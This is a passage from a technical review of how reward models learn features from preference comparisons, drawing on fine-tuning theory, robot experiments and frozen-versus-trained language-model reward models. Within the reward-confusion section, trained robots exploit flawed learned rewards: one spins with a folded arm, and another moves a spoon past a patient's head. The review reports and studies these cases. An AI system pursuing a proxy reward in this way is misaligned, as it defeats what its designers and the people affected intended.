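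One cause is a head that starts from random weights. Suppose a backbone has a single feature, accuracy plus clarity, which is exactly the reward behind the raters' choices, so the correct head weight is 1. Every training pair differs in accuracy but not in clarity, and the head happens to start at 0.2. If engineers train only the head, it rises to 1, and clarity also gets the correct weight. If they train both layers at the same rate, the backbone changes too. The head stops at about 0.79 and the backbone's coefficient on accuracy at about 1.26, because their product is then 1. The coefficient on clarity is still 1, since no training pair affected it, so the reward gives clarity a weight of about 0.79. The model predicts choices correctly on pairs like those in training, but gives clarity too little weight when responses differ in it. If the head had started at 2, clarity would have ended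 with a weight of about 1.82.

Training the head first and then the whole network prevents the distortion in the example, because the head reaches 1 and leaves nothing for the backbone to correct. When a feature is missing, however, Boursier and Flammarion show that this only delays the distortion. The head first gives the existing features weights that compensate for the missing one, just as length stood in for politeness in the previous section. Once the network starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change again, and the pretrained features shift with them.

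Their own method trains the head much faster than the hidden layer. The target is a sum of m + 1 features, each produced by a ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if positive and zero otherwise. Pretraining has learned m of the features and left one spare unit with very small random weights. During training, the length of each unit's weight vector stays constant, and its direction turns at a rate inversely proportional to the square of that length. For the same gradient, a spare unit of length 0.01 therefore turns 10,000 times as fast as a pretrained unit of length 1, so it can align with the missing feature's direction before the pretrained features have moved noticeably.

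The main theorem covers the limiting case in which only the spare unit turns and the head adjusts instantly. With high probability, the spare unit then converges to the missing feature. The number of examples this takes is proportional to the input dimension d, however many features pretraining had already found. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. The proof also requires d to be at least on the order of m², because otherwise the spare unit may well start at a point from which it converges to a wrong solution.

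In a simulation with 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, the two-timescale method learned the missing feature with almost no distortion. Specifying all 21 features takes 10,500 numbers, far more than the number of examples, but specifying the missing one takes only 500, an eighth of the number of examples. Training only the head left an error it could not reduce. Full fine-tuning and head-first training both overfitted and distorted the pretrained features. Penalizing movement of the hidden weights away from their pretrained values worked about as well as the two-timescale method, though both were slow. Every method except training only the head reached almost zero training loss, so a low training loss does not show that the pretrained features were preserved.

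Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, study how the benefit of pretraining depends on how the pretraining task relates to the new task. Their networks are infinitely wide but scaled so that they still learn features, and the strength of feature learning can be set separately for each training stage. In the simplest version, both tasks are linear and the features are frozen after pretraining. If pretraining data are plentiful, the learned representation amplifies the one direction that the pretraining task used. If this amplification (χ in their formula) is 2 and the new task has half as many examples as input dimensions, the error without pretraining is 0.5. With pretraining, it is 0.125 if the two tasks depend on the same direction, about 0.41 if the alignment between their directions is 0.5, and still 0.5 if they are unrelated.

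Extremely rich pretraining can be harmful because the representation collapses to the single direction that the pretraining task used. With plentiful pretraining data, the remaining error on the new task is 1 − α², where α is the alignment. At an alignment of 0.8 the error is 0.36, and more examples of the new task do not reduce it. With limited pretraining data, the representation also picks up noise, which can make it worse than no pretraining. A complete collapse is unlikely in a language model, whose pretraining covers far more than one linear task, but the result shows how a frozen representation can leave error that later data cannot remove.

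Lauditi and colleagues also let the network learn features in the second stage. A network pretrained on a linear function learned the square of that function from 100 examples better than one trained from scratch. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a related second-degree polynomial, because the network initially relied on complicated components that were unnecessary for the simpler task. Richer training in the second stage sped up early learning but also made the network forget more of the first task. In general, pretraining helped most when there was little data for the second task.

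### Evidence from language models

Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved that fine-tuning a pretrained language model can be lazy if the task is framed as a suitable prompt, a text for the model to complete. They also bounded the difference between the kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning, which helps to explain why LoRA works. In their experiments, however, fine-tuning was not always lazy, and meaningful prompts were critical. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. The result does not carry over directly to a standard reward model, which gets its score from a new head instead of a text completion.

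Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make training lazier by penalising changes to the parameters' pretrained values. For squared error, they prove a bound on the gap between the trained model and its lazy approximation. They then used LoRA to train RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy was 79.7%, and its predictions differed from those of the lazy approximation by a KL divergence of 0.21. A moderate penalty reduced the divergence to 0.14 and left accuracy at 79.6%. A penalty five times as strong reduced it to 0.11, but accuracy fell to 74.6%. On this task, then, the moderate penalty kept the model closer to its pretrained features with almost no loss of accuracy.

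How much the kernel changes also depends on the type of training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning. The kernel changed little under reinforcement learning but often changed substantially under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples. Reward models also learn from a fixed dataset, so their training is probably more like supervised fine-tuning in this respect. If so, we should not assume that it is lazy, although LoRA, small learning rates and short training all make lazy training more likely.

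### From squared error to comparisons

The theorems on pretraining and fine-tuning described above rely on assumptions that reward models do not meet. The cost formula and the explicit error formulas of Lauditi and colleagues assume linear networks with squared error, although Lauditi and colleagues' more general theory allows other losses and non-linear networks. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem assumes two-layer networks with squared error, normally distributed inputs and features at right angles to one another. A reward model has dozens of layers and learns from choices through the Bradley–Terry loss.

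With squared error, every example has a target value, and training can stop once the network predicts it. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores grows. If a model orders every training pair correctly, enough training can move its parameters beyond the region where the lazy approximation is accurate. Stopping early prevents this. Disagreement among raters about the same pairs also prevents it, because finite score differences then minimize the loss. The distortion example still applies to comparisons, because it depends only on how the two layers share the adjustment, not on the form of the loss.

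Several recent theories deal with comparisons, but they leave out either pretraining or changes to the features. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates the accuracy of a deep reward model to its depth and width. Its guarantee applies to the network that best fits the comparisons, and does not describe how training reaches that network from a pretrained one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a pairwise loss helps, for reward functions that are linear or come from a finite list. Tong and Pehlevan cover rich training with a logistic loss on pairs, but without pretraining, and their labels record whether two inputs are the same rather than which is better.

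Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come closest to the standard reward model. They calculate how one training step on a single comparison changes the score of some other answer. If the backbone is frozen, the change is approximately

Δr = η × σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) × h · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate and h is the other answer's hidden state. The score therefore rises if that answer's hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. How the model generalises depends on the hidden states that pretraining produced.

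Training the backbone adds another term, which Razin and colleagues leave out of their analysis because it depends on the details of the network. For a single small step, this term follows from the gradients given earlier and has the same form as the first term, but with w · ∂h/∂θ in place of each hidden state. The head's weights, w, appear in it twice, so halving them reduces the term to a quarter of its size. A small initial head therefore keeps the backbone's contribution small early in training, though that contribution can increase as the head grows.

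Razin and colleagues tested their predictions on models in which they trained every parameter. In one experiment, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed with it. After training, reward models with a head on the hidden state ranked paraphrases of these answers perfectly. Models that computed the reward from a language model's own output probabilities ranked only about 2% of them correctly. The researchers also fitted a linear separator to the hidden states of the training answers. It ranked every paraphrase pair correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for base models. The hidden states alone were therefore nearly enough for this task, so the reward models' success is not evidence that the comparisons had created a new feature.

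## Experiments with robots and simulated agents

In robotics, researchers know which quantities a reward model receives as input, and in simulation they usually also know the true reward. They can therefore check whether the model learned a feature that was not among its inputs when it was trained on preference comparisons.

### Features from designers, weights from comparisons

Several experiments share a driving simulator that Sadigh and colleagues used in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). One car changes lanes along a fixed path. A participant sees two possible paths for a second car and picks the better one. The reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features, and the program chooses each new pair so that the answer will rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. According to Katz and colleagues, the participants' rewards were so similar that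 the best paths under them were almost indistinguishable. This happened either because people agree about driving or because the features could not express their differences.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* uses 30 features drawn from consultations with engineers who knew aerospace simulation. They include altitude, roll angle, g-force and the distance to a second aircraft. The method uses preference comparisons not just to weight these features but to build a decision tree, a hierarchy of yes-or-no rules about single features. It grows the tree by adding whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices.

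One task was to chase an aircraft on an erratic course. The program that stood in for a human judge heavily penalised any drop below an altitude of 50. The best tree recovered this threshold from 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. "Altitude below 50" is a new feature in one sense, because no weighted sum of the original 30 features can express a sudden drop in reward at that height. But the designers had already supplied altitude as a feature, so the comparisons only had to determine the threshold. The tree missed the judge's ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft (its lowest distance threshold was 43.3), and it used some features that the judge did not use.

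On a scale where random flying scores 0% and agents trained on the true reward score 100%, agents trained on the trees typically scored 88–96% across three tasks. When neural networks using the same 30 features replaced the trees, agents scored at least 98.6%. Comparisons were therefore enough to train competent agents given a good list of features, at least when a program supplied the comparisons without errors.

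### Learning a feature from comparisons alone

Katz and colleagues suspected that the driving features were too coarse to tell drivers apart. They first showed each of 15 participants 100 pairs of paths and estimated weights for the four hand-written features. They then added the learned fifth feature described earlier and trained its neural network on 70 of each participant's choices. They used the other 30 to pick the best 5 of 40 training runs and tested on 75 further pairs. The researchers also trained the weights but updated them only once every 20 passes through the data, so most of the learning happened in the network.

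Prediction improved for every driver except the one whose choices the hand-written features had already predicted best. The fifth feature also changed the cars' best paths. With only the hand-written features, these paths were nearly identical for all drivers except one, who had often chosen paths that went backwards. With the fifth feature added, the paths differed between drivers, and all but one were safe. Some of this variety may be noise, since 70 choices is very little data for a neural network. But noise would not have improved predictions on new pairs, so the hand-written features did not capture some real differences between drivers.

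The learned features mostly refined what the designers had already thought of. The hand-written heading feature is the sine of the car's angle, so it is highest when the car points straight down the road, lower when it points sideways and lowest when it points backwards. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply at straight ahead and fell quickly to its minimum on either side. It was also low near the other car and outside the lanes. Most drivers' learned features combined speed, heading and collision avoidance in a similar way, and adding a second learned feature brought no significant improvement.

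Because the network received the distance to the other car but not the direction, it had to give the same value to being ahead of that car and being behind it. When the researchers added an input based on the gap along the road and the cars' relative speed, the feature for the same driver favoured being ahead. This did not happen for every driver.

### Teaching the missing feature directly

Bobu and colleagues have a person teach the robot a feature separately from the reward. A robot arm carries a cup along the path that scores best under its current features and weights. If the person dislikes the path, they push the arm, and the robot must infer whether the push concerns a feature it already has.

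Suppose that its only feature is height above the table, and the person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. The push barely changes the height, so a much lighter push would have had the same effect on the robot's features. The robot calculates the lightest such push, a*, and compares it with the actual push, a:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

If the squared size of the actual push is 9 and that of the lightest equivalent push is 8, the difference is 1, and the known features explain the push well. If the lightest equivalent has a squared size of 1, the difference is 8, and the confidence is an eighth as high. When confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot requests a new feature. Without one, it would have to treat the push as evidence about height, the only feature it could reweight.

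The person teaches the feature with feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they hold the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it steadily away until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. The method assumes that the feature falls throughout each trace, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A neural network φ learns from these pairs through

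P(φ(s) > φ(s′)) = σ( φ(s) − φ(s′) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in one of the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650. A second term in the loss pushes the starts of all the traces towards one value and the ends towards another.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. It updates the new feature's weight in proportion to how much the push changed that feature along the path, then plans a new path.

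Bobu and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which the arm lacked one relevant feature. They compared it with a neural network that received the known features and learned the rest from complete demonstrations of the task. At every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations, the rewards built on taught features were closer to the true reward. However, the experts who gave the traces knew how the algorithm worked. The researchers also had to choose the inputs for each feature. Training on both positions and orientations was surprisingly difficult because the two were spuriously correlated, so they reported results with only one or the other.

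Twelve people new to the method then taught the robot three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in accuracy to the experts' than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature and a novice's version was added, the resulting reward still beat the network trained on demonstrations, although an expert had given those demonstrations on the physical arm. When all the features came from novices, the reward did not reliably beat that network. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, whereas a user at home would have to recognise what was missing.

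The two experiments support teaching features separately from the reward. Neither tested feature traces against ordinary comparisons between whole paths, so they don't show that such comparisons would have failed.

### Starting without a list of features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the robot's state, without a list of features. A person can demonstrate the task, correct part of a movement or rank several movements. The method turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons by generating slightly altered versions of the person's movement and training the network to score the original higher.

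In one simulation, every version of the method received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings produced better behaviour than six of any one kind or three each of any two kinds. The mixture also did about as well as a rival method that was given all the relevant features. Six rankings are too few to show what rankings alone could achieve with more data, but the result suggests that learning from them alone is slow at first.

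Another simulation tested how a missing feature affects learning from preferences. Each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then stated ten preferences, based on three features. A method that fitted weights to all three features did better than Mehta and Losey's network, which was given no features. When the researchers removed one feature, that method got worse with each added preference, because it had to explain every choice with the remaining two, and it ended up doing worse than the network. The network also did better after ten preferences than after the demonstration alone, so the preferences taught it something about the reward that nobody had written down as a feature.

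Mehta and Losey also tested their network against Bobu and colleagues' method. When the robot knew every feature, the network did as well or worse. When one or all of the features were missing, the network did better on all three tasks, even though the other method received ten extra feature traces for each missing feature. This conflicts with Bobu and colleagues' finding that teaching features separately works better than learning the reward in a single step. But the two teams gave their single-step learners different feedback. Bobu and colleagues' version learned only from complete demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's received one demonstration and then 19 corrections, each a response to what the robot had just done. Such corrections may reduce the need to teach features separately.

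Features can also come from the agent's own experience, without human input. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) train an encoder to turn a state and an action into a representation from which a simple function can predict the next state's representation. A linear layer on top of the encoder computes the reward. Training alternates between updating the encoder on everything the agent has done so far and fitting the reward model to a small number of comparisons, which also adjust the encoder.

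The table shows how well simulated walking and running agents performed. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The baseline is PEBBLE, an existing method. The dynamics-aware method has two figures, one for each of two versions of the prediction task.

| Task | Baseline, 50 comparisons | Dynamics-aware, 50 comparisons | Baseline, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
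| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 and 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 and 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.63 and 0.70 | 0.86 |

On the two-legged task, learning the dynamics improved performance nearly as much as 450 extra comparisons did. One version did not help on the four-legged task, and results varied considerably between runs. The gains don't seem to come from just any additional training task, because a task based on altered images barely changed performance with 50 comparisons when Metcalf and colleagues used it in place of the dynamics task. On tasks where an arm manipulated objects, successive states looked so similar that one version gave every state the same representation. The other version usually helped, but less than it did with walking. All the comparisons came from programs, some of which were designed to make errors.

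### Rewards that depend on the wrong cause

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still depend on the wrong features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to the behavior of agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. The agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

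Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding robot, described earlier, failed when its reward model could not observe the food. In the experiments below, the reward model received everything the true reward depends on, plus some irrelevant quantities. The table gives the share of trials in which the trained robot succeeded.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on the true reward |
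|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

When trained on the most data, the reward models predicted 93–98% of new choices correctly. But in each task they scored the failing robot's behaviour higher than that of the robot trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward, not from how the robots learned from it. The feeding result depends heavily on the set-up, since a separate experiment on the same task reached the 97.3% reported earlier.

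The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in that data. The learned reward for the feeding task used the signed distance between spoon and mouth, while the true reward used the absolute distance. The two measures agree in front of the face, and almost every training path approached from there. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head, so the learned reward was higher for moving the spoon past the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

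The data were less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The largest set contained every possible pair among only 324 paths, which the researchers made by adding random actions to a skilled robot's behaviour. If hardly any of those paths contained spinning, comparing more pairs of them could not show that spinning is bad. In the aircraft study, the judge compared each new flight with earlier ones while the agent was still learning, so the data included the agent's mistakes. This may partly explain why the neural networks in that study did so well, though they also had better features to work with.

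Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but could not help the feeding robot, because the true reward also used its misleading input. Larger networks did not consistently help either. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict good behaviour. Some reward models that predicted 99.5% of choices correctly led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5%.

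The scratching task comes closest to a direct test of whether comparisons can create a feature. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network received all the quantities needed to compute this. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks, error-free preferences and removing the irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed to scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network learned simpler correlations involving only a few variables, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on easy features than on hard ones.

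### Asking people which features matter

The simplest remedy for a reward model that uses the wrong feature may be to ask people about that feature. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants compare mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They pick the better mushroom, say which one has the better colour, the better smell and so on, and describe in words what mattered. The reward model is a weighted sum of learned values for each feature, and its loss gives equal weight to choices between mushrooms and choices between feature values.

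The descriptions supply additional training data. If a participant doesn't mention a feature, the method treats it as irrelevant to that choice and swaps its values between the two options. Suppose option A has feature values (0, 1), option B has (10, 2), and the participant prefers A because of the first feature. The method adds a made-up comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If only one of six features matters, a single choice can yield up to 31 additional comparisons. The swaps also break any correlation between the irrelevant features and the choice. Such correlations misled Tien and colleagues' reward models.

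In simulations, the full method needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where real people provided the descriptions and GPT-4 converted them into a list of relevant features. Peng and colleagues then tested the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and the results agreed with the simulations. Participants who answered feature questions took significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but participants who also gave descriptions did not. With such small groups, this odd result may be chance. All the participants applied scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study did not test whether people can report what drives their own preferences.

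The list of six features is fixed from the start, so the answers can only indicate which features matter and in which direction. Peng and colleagues also note that some preferences don't break down into separate features. For example, a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### Is a bare comparison enough?

Preference comparisons alone can create a feature. Katz and colleagues' driving experiment shows this, and Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments suggest it. But the driving network had only four hand-picked inputs, and on the scratching task, 52,326 comparisons did not produce a feature that a designer could describe in one sentence.

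Part of the explanation is that learning a hard feature reduces the loss on comparisons only slightly. The scratching reward model already predicted 92.8% of new choices correctly, so a feature that identified scratches exactly could have corrected at most 7.2% of them, even though the robot's success depended almost entirely on that feature.

Most of the richer signals in these studies are also converted into comparisons. Feature traces become comparisons between states, demonstrations and corrections become comparisons with altered movements, and descriptions become comparisons with swapped features. The obstacle is therefore probably that whole behaviours differ in many properties at once, any of which might explain a person's choice, rather than the comparison format itself. A feature trace covers one property at a time, and a swap changes irrelevant properties while keeping the choice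 fixed. None of these studies tested whether ordinary comparisons would work as well if researchers chose pairs that isolate the missing feature.

Metcalf and colleagues' method is the exception, because its additional signal comes from unlabelled experience instead of people. It is also the closest to how engineers build reward models for language, where pretraining supplies a representation before feedback begins. The other neural reward models here were small and had no pretraining. Tien and colleagues' standard network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, so its failure to learn scratching is weak evidence of what a large pretrained model could learn. If pretraining has already produced a feature like "has just scratched", comparisons only need to give it weight.

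## Language-model experiments that freeze or train the pretrained layers

Researchers can test whether preference feedback has to change a language model's features by training two reward models from the same base model on the same comparisons, one with its backbone frozen and one with its backbone trained. If the frozen model does as well as the other, the pretrained features were good enough. If it does worse, training the backbone helped, though not necessarily by adding a new feature.

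### Same base model, same comparisons

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, using gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They trained reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two benchmarks with different prompts and answers. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly. The last column is for a method, explained below, that protects the pretrained features during training.

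| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone | Trained with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Held-out pairs | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Held-out pairs | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Held-out pairs | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
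| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

On held-out pairs, training the backbone helped at every data size, and its advantage grew from 3.9 to 8.3 points. The frozen model stopped improving at about 64%, even though the largest dataset had ten times as many comparisons as the middle one. This plateau is what we would expect if the frozen model had already found the best weights for its features. The head probably didn't cause the plateau, because the frozen model had a non-linear head while the trained one had only a linear head. The training was also fairly restricted, since Yang and colleagues used LoRA for all of these runs.

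The results on HHH-Alignment are less clear. The frozen model led the trained one by 3.7 points with 8,000 pairs but trailed it by 7.0 with 400,000. Yang and colleagues attribute the trained model's deficit with 8,000 pairs to a randomly initialised head distorting the pretrained features, as in the theory described earlier. But the two models were level on MT-Bench with the same number of pairs. The frozen model's score on HHH-Alignment also fell by 2.4 points between the smallest and largest datasets, while its accuracy on held-out pairs rose slightly, so differences of a few points on this benchmark may be due to chance. The trained model's lead with 400,000 pairs is larger, and it also led on MT-Bench with that many pairs.

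### Letting the features change, but not too far

The method in the last column, which Yang and colleagues call the generalizable reward model (GRM), keeps the part of the language model that predicts text. A reward head and the original text-prediction head both read the same hidden states, and training minimises a combination of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (text loss)

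text loss = −log σ( β log π(y_chosen | x) )

Here π is the probability that the text-prediction head gives to the chosen answer, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The text loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text while they adapt to the comparisons. The text loss can contribute significantly to the total even though α is small. If the log-probability of a chosen answer is −200, its text loss is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the total, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss that starts at 0.693.

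The protected model did better than the ordinary trained one in every row of the table. When trained on only 40,000 pairs, it still beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000 pairs on both outside benchmarks. The protected model had a non-linear head in these runs and the ordinary model had a linear one, but a protected version with a linear head also did well. On RewardBench, a broader benchmark for reward models, the linear-head version raised the average score of a model built on Mistral-7B-Instruct from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. Yang and colleagues also trained every parameter of a model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an earlier reward model with the same base and data.

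The gains may not all come from preserving features. The text loss uses only the chosen answers, so it also trains the backbone on the same feedback in a second way. Averaging the scores of three ordinary reward models raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 76.8% with 400,000 pairs, about half of the improvement from the text loss. Some of the ordinary model's errors were therefore probably due to chance variation in a single training run. With 40,000 pairs, though, averaging achieved less than a quarter of the text loss's improvement.

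Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, limit changes to the hidden states more directly, with a method they call representation anchoring. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and add a loss penalty for the average squared difference between its hidden states and the reward model's on the tokens of each answer. They tested the method under preference shift, in which a reward model learns from one preference dataset and then judges pairs from others about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

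Their labels came from a small model rather than directly from people. This model, the teacher, first learned from half of a dataset's original preference labels and then labelled the other half. A larger model, the student, learned only from the teacher's labels. The table shows one such experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student from the Llama family. The student learned from HelpSteer3, and the other two datasets were new to it. Each figure is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

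| Constraint on the student's training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Stopping early | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Lower-rank LoRA | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Averaging the weights with the pretrained ones | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Penalty on changes to parameters | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on changes to hidden states | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

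Every constraint helped on the new datasets, which fits the idea that unconstrained training damages features that would have transferred. But the students still had to change their hidden states. The weakest of the three penalty strengths that Le and colleagues tried worked best, both on the training dataset and on the others.

Anchoring did not always help. A Qwen3-8B student, also trained on HelpSteer3, scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring and only 0.04 below without it. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and annotation rules at the same time, so they can't show that changes in the representation caused the failures. Using a model's labels seems to matter less. On new datasets, unconstrained students fell an average of 6.37 points short of the strong-supervised ceiling, and the weak labels accounted for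 only 1.15 of those points.

### Getting more out of a frozen backbone

Yang and colleagues conclude from their frozen model's low scores that pretrained features alone are not enough to learn preferences. But a frozen model can also score badly because its training data don't identify the right features, or because its head takes its input from the wrong layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gives evidence for both explanations in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text.

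The study trained reward models on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback, with the 2-billion-parameter backbone either frozen or fully trained. It also trained a reward model with a frozen backbone on 15,000 pairs that needed no judge. Each of these pairs has a web caption and a copy with one detail changed, such as the colour of a fence, and the original always counts as better. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks. The Multimodal RewardBench figures leave out visual question answering and a category that mostly measured answer length. The VL-RewardBench figures leave out items that overlap with RLAIF-V.

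| Training pairs | Backbone | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Edited captions | Frozen | 57.4 | 74.7 |

With the RLAIF-V pairs, training the backbone added 6.9 and 5.5 points. Keeping the backbone frozen and switching to pairs of original and edited captions added 3.0 and 7.5 points, so the frozen model beat the trained one on VL-RewardBench. The frozen backbone therefore already had much of the information needed for this benchmark, but the head had not learned to use it from the RLAIF-V comparisons. An edited caption differs from the original in a single fact, so the head has few other differences to learn from. Each result comes from a single run, and the captions contained more than twice as much text as the RLAIF-V answers, so the comparison is not perfectly fair.

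Training the backbone doesn't make up for badly chosen pairs. When every rejected caption in the training pairs came from a different image, a fully trained model ranked 99% of similar pairs correctly but did slightly worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the language model did before any reward training. The model could rank such pairs by general topic, length and style, without checking details.

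The choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of pairs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a head on the sixth layer from the top scored 63.3% on the Multimodal RewardBench categories, compared with 57.5% for a head on the last layer. A language model's last layer is used to predict the next word, and some information useful for judging an answer is apparently easier to extract from earlier layers. Yang and colleagues' head on a frozen backbone used only the last layer, so their figure of 64% may understate how much useful information the backbone contained.

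Better supervision can also improve rewards computed from the pretrained features. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* tested its probes on the original Qwen3 backbone as well as the Bradley–Terry-trained one described earlier. Two larger models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, instruction following, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Five linear probes learned to predict these scores from the frozen hidden states, and the reward is the average of their predictions. The table shows the mean score on four benchmarks, one of which consists of teachers' choices between answers from educational software.

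| Reward model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, LoRA training on 95,017 comparisons | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Probes on the original backbone | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Probes on the backbone after that LoRA training | 66.02 | 68.06 |

Training on comparisons improved the features for this purpose by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. But probes on the original backbone were about 3.5 points better than the ordinary reward model, whose backbone and head were both trained on ten times as many pairs as the probes. The original hidden states contained more useful information than the ordinary reward model's score did.

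The probes learned from graded scores instead of preference labels, so this experiment does not compare frozen and trained backbones under equal feedback. The teachers that gave the scores may be better judges than the people and programs behind the comparisons. The probes also read six layers instead of one, but that seems to explain little, since restricting them to the last layer lowered their results by only 0.8 and 0.2 points. Having five separate criteria does not explain most of the gain either, since a single probe that predicted the average of the five scores reached 65.85 and 66.98 on the adapted backbones. The graded scores from strong teachers are therefore the most likely explanation.

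### Scoring from a pretrained dictionary

Another way to fix the features in advance is to use a sparse autoencoder. This network learns from ordinary text to represent a hidden state as a few active entries from a large dictionary, by trying to reconstruct the hidden state from those entries. Many of the entries correspond to something a person can name. A reward model that scores answers using these entries has features that resemble the hand-written lists in robotics, except that they come from pretraining.

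Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind, called SARM, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using 50 million text sequences and no preference labels. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the hidden states have 4,096 entries and the dictionary has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle one and put a linear head on the dictionary.

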